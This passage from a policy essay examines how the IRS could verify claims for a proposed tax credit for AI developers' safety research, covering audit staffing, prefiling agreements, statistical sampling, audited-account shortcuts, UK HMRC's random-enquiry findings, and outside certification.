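The main obstacle to auditing them well would be a shortage of qualified engineers, not money. Suppose the audit of our developer takes two revenue agents, two engineers and a data specialist a full year, at $200,000 each, plus $500,000 for outside experts. The audit would cost $1.5m, which the IRS would recover by winning just over 9 percent of the disputed $16.3m. But ten such audits would occupy 20 engineers, about one in seven of those the IRS has left if the ProPublica figures still hold, and few of them are likely to have trained a large model.

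Agreements made in advance would use the tax authority's time better. Under a prefiling agreement, the IRS and a company settle an issue before the company files its return. The agreement can cover the current year and up to four later ones, and the IRS lists the research credit as a suitable issue. An AI developer and the IRS could agree on what counts as an equally capable model, how to price computing power, and which experiments would support an estimate. They shouldn't fix a percentage for all five years, because the work will change.

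When a cost has no true split, settling the dispute afterward can reward the developer for claiming more. Roberson and colleagues report that IRS teams increasingly encourage fast-track settlement, in which a mediator helps the two sides resolve a specific issue. If the IRS puts Project B's qualifying cost at $30m and the developer puts it at $80m, they may well settle at $55m. The credit would then be $13.75m, instead of $7.5m under the IRS's figure. If the developer had initially claimed $100m, the midpoint would have been $65m.

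### Statistical sampling

Large companies can't review every project and employee, so the IRS sometimes lets them examine a random sample and apply the result to the whole. The rules are in Revenue Procedure 2011-42, which the current instructions for Form 6765 cite. A company normally has to claim the low end of the estimate's margin of error (the 95 percent one-sided confidence limit). It can claim the estimate itself if the margin is no more than 10 percent of the estimate, or an amount between the two if the margin is between 10 and 15 percent.

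Project B's staff cost $60m and spent a third of their time on work that was only for safety. Suppose the developer randomly samples 100 weeks of individual employees' work, and reviewers find that exactly a third were safety weeks. The low end of the margin is about 25.6 percent, so the developer can claim $15.3m. With 600 weeks and the same result, the margin falls to 9.5 percent of the estimate, and the developer can claim the full $20m. The extra $4.7m is worth about $1.2m in credit. If each additional week takes two hours of staff time to review, the larger sample costs about $280,000 more.

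This rule suits a safety credit because the developer bears the cost of its own uncertainty. Sampling also works well for annotators' comparisons and small computing jobs, which are numerous and similar. It can't help with the main training run, because there is only one. If reviewers don't know how to classify a week that served both safety and capabilities, sampling 6,000 weeks instead of 600 won't make their classifications more reliable.

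Section G has made sampling more awkward. A company that samples must attach its sampling plan and still report costs for its largest components, even if none of them were sampled. Roberson and colleagues say this undermines the purpose of sampling. In March 2026 an IRS senior adviser, David Hudson, agreed that the current instructions were wrong on this point and said companies should expect changes. Filing a sampling plan doesn't mean the IRS has accepted the sample, so the developer could still lose the claim years later if the reviewers' instructions turned out to be biased.

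### Starting from the audited accounts

The second shortcut lets large companies start from the research expense in their audited accounts. It is named after ASC 730, the US accounting standard for research and development. Under a 2017 IRS directive, an eligible company subtracts costs that the tax credit doesn't cover from that expense and uses the result for its claim. If the company follows the steps, examiners generally accept the figure as sufficient evidence.

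The directive still applies under the current instructions. To use it, a company needs at least $10m of assets and audited accounts that follow US accounting standards and show research as a separate figure. It must also use those accounts to reconcile its book profit with its taxable income.

A company that uses the directive enters the resulting amount as a single line in Section G. If that line covers at least 80 percent of the company's qualified research expenses, the company doesn't have to report any business components. Our developer could therefore claim for most of its research without mentioning Project A, B or C.

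The audited figure of $1,000m for research is not divided by purpose. This doesn't matter for the ordinary credit, but it means the figure can't show how much the developer spent on safety. The examiner could still use the figure as a ceiling by requiring the developer's safety, capabilities and mixed costs to add up to it, which would catch any cost counted twice.

Congress could go further and require a note to the accounts with separate amounts for safety projects, capabilities projects, mixed projects and shared infrastructure. An accountant could check those amounts against project records. The shortcut would then cover everything except the mixed projects and how they affect the split of shared infrastructure.

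Publishing the note wouldn't necessarily stop a developer from overstating its safety spending. Unlike shortening a processor's assumed lifespan, relabelling research as safety doesn't lower reported profits, and the developer may also want to tell customers and regulators that it spends a lot on safety.

### What the UK learned from random checks

Britain's tax reliefs for research show how much error a tax authority can miss. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which runs them, had estimated that less than 5 percent of the money was lost to error and fraud. It then opened enquiries into several hundred randomly chosen claims from 2020–21, instead of only suspicious ones, and raised its estimate for that year to 16.7 percent, or £1.13bn. The rate was 24.4 percent in the scheme for small and medium companies and 3.6 percent in the scheme that large companies used. The overall estimate for the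 following year was 17.6 percent.

The UK has since required more information with each claim. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit an online form that breaks down their costs, describes their main projects, and names a senior officer responsible for the claim and any adviser who helped with it. Many new claimants also have to notify HMRC in advance. The US did almost the reverse when it decided to drop project descriptions from original returns.

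Claims fell by about a quarter in 2023–24, while the total value of the relief hardly changed, so the companies that stopped claiming were mostly small. HMRC estimates error and fraud at about 8 percent for 2023–24 and about 6 percent for 2024–25. These falls can't be attributed entirely to the reporting duties, because in the same period the government cut the relief for small companies and HMRC assigned far more staff to checking claims. Random enquiries take years to finish, so the later figures are partly projections that depend on HMRC's assumptions about how well its measures worked. Some of the companies that stopped claiming may have had valid claims that weren't worth the paperwork.

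The low error rate among large UK companies does not show that a safety credit, whose claimants would also be large, would pay only for safety work. HMRC can count a claim as wrong only if it can show what the right answer was. If a developer claimed $80m for Project B under a law that asked only for a reasonable share, a random audit might record no error, even if the credit was paying for a lot of capabilities work.

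With so few claimants, the IRS could examine every large developer, rather than a random sample of developers, and check randomly chosen costs within each claim. It should include some costs that the developer classed as capabilities. Examiners who looked only at safety items would find mistakes that raised the claim but none that lowered it, so they couldn't tell carelessness from a consistent bias.

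### What an accountant or an AI specialist could certify

Congress could also require a developer to pay an outside accounting firm for a report before the developer files. The firm could do the kind of checks accountants routinely do, confirming that the developer's costs match its ledger, that its processor hours add up to the total, that it used the allocation key named in the law, and that it recalculated last year's figure after any change of method.

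Accountants could say much less about the 40 percent. To give an opinion, an accountant needs criteria clear enough for two competent people to reach similar answers. "The share attributable to safety" doesn't meet that standard, unlike "processor hours at the average rate for each type of chip." An accountant can instead carry out an agreed list of checks and report the results without an opinion. That would be useful to the IRS as long as nobody mistook it for approval of the percentage.

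An AI specialist could read the code for a safety test, inspect a sample of the harm comparisons, and judge whether a capabilities-only version of Project B would have needed them. She might conclude that the incremental cost was between $25m and $35m. She couldn't confirm that it was exactly $30m, but the range would still be useful because it rules out $80m. She would depend on the developer for access to its records and models.

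A specialist who hopes for more work from the developer has a reason to choose $35m over $25m, and in a small field many qualified people have worked for a claimant or would like to. The IRS or a technical agency could keep a list of approved specialists and assign one to each claim at the developer's expense. If an accounting firm spent 1,000 hours at $400 an hour and a specialist spent 500 hours at $600, the two reports would cost $700,000, or 2.8 percent of a $25m credit. For a small company with a $500,000 credit, they would cost more than the credit, so only large claims should require both reports.

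Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier AI developers from 2028, but these concern safety practices rather than research accounts, so they are unlikely to establish how much a developer spent. An auditor could confirm that the company runs its tests for dangerous behavior without learning that they cost $8m. The audit might still help the IRS establish that the tests exist and that the developer uses them. To check claims for the credit as well, the auditor would need access to payroll and computing records, a legal definition of safety cost, and an accountant on the team.
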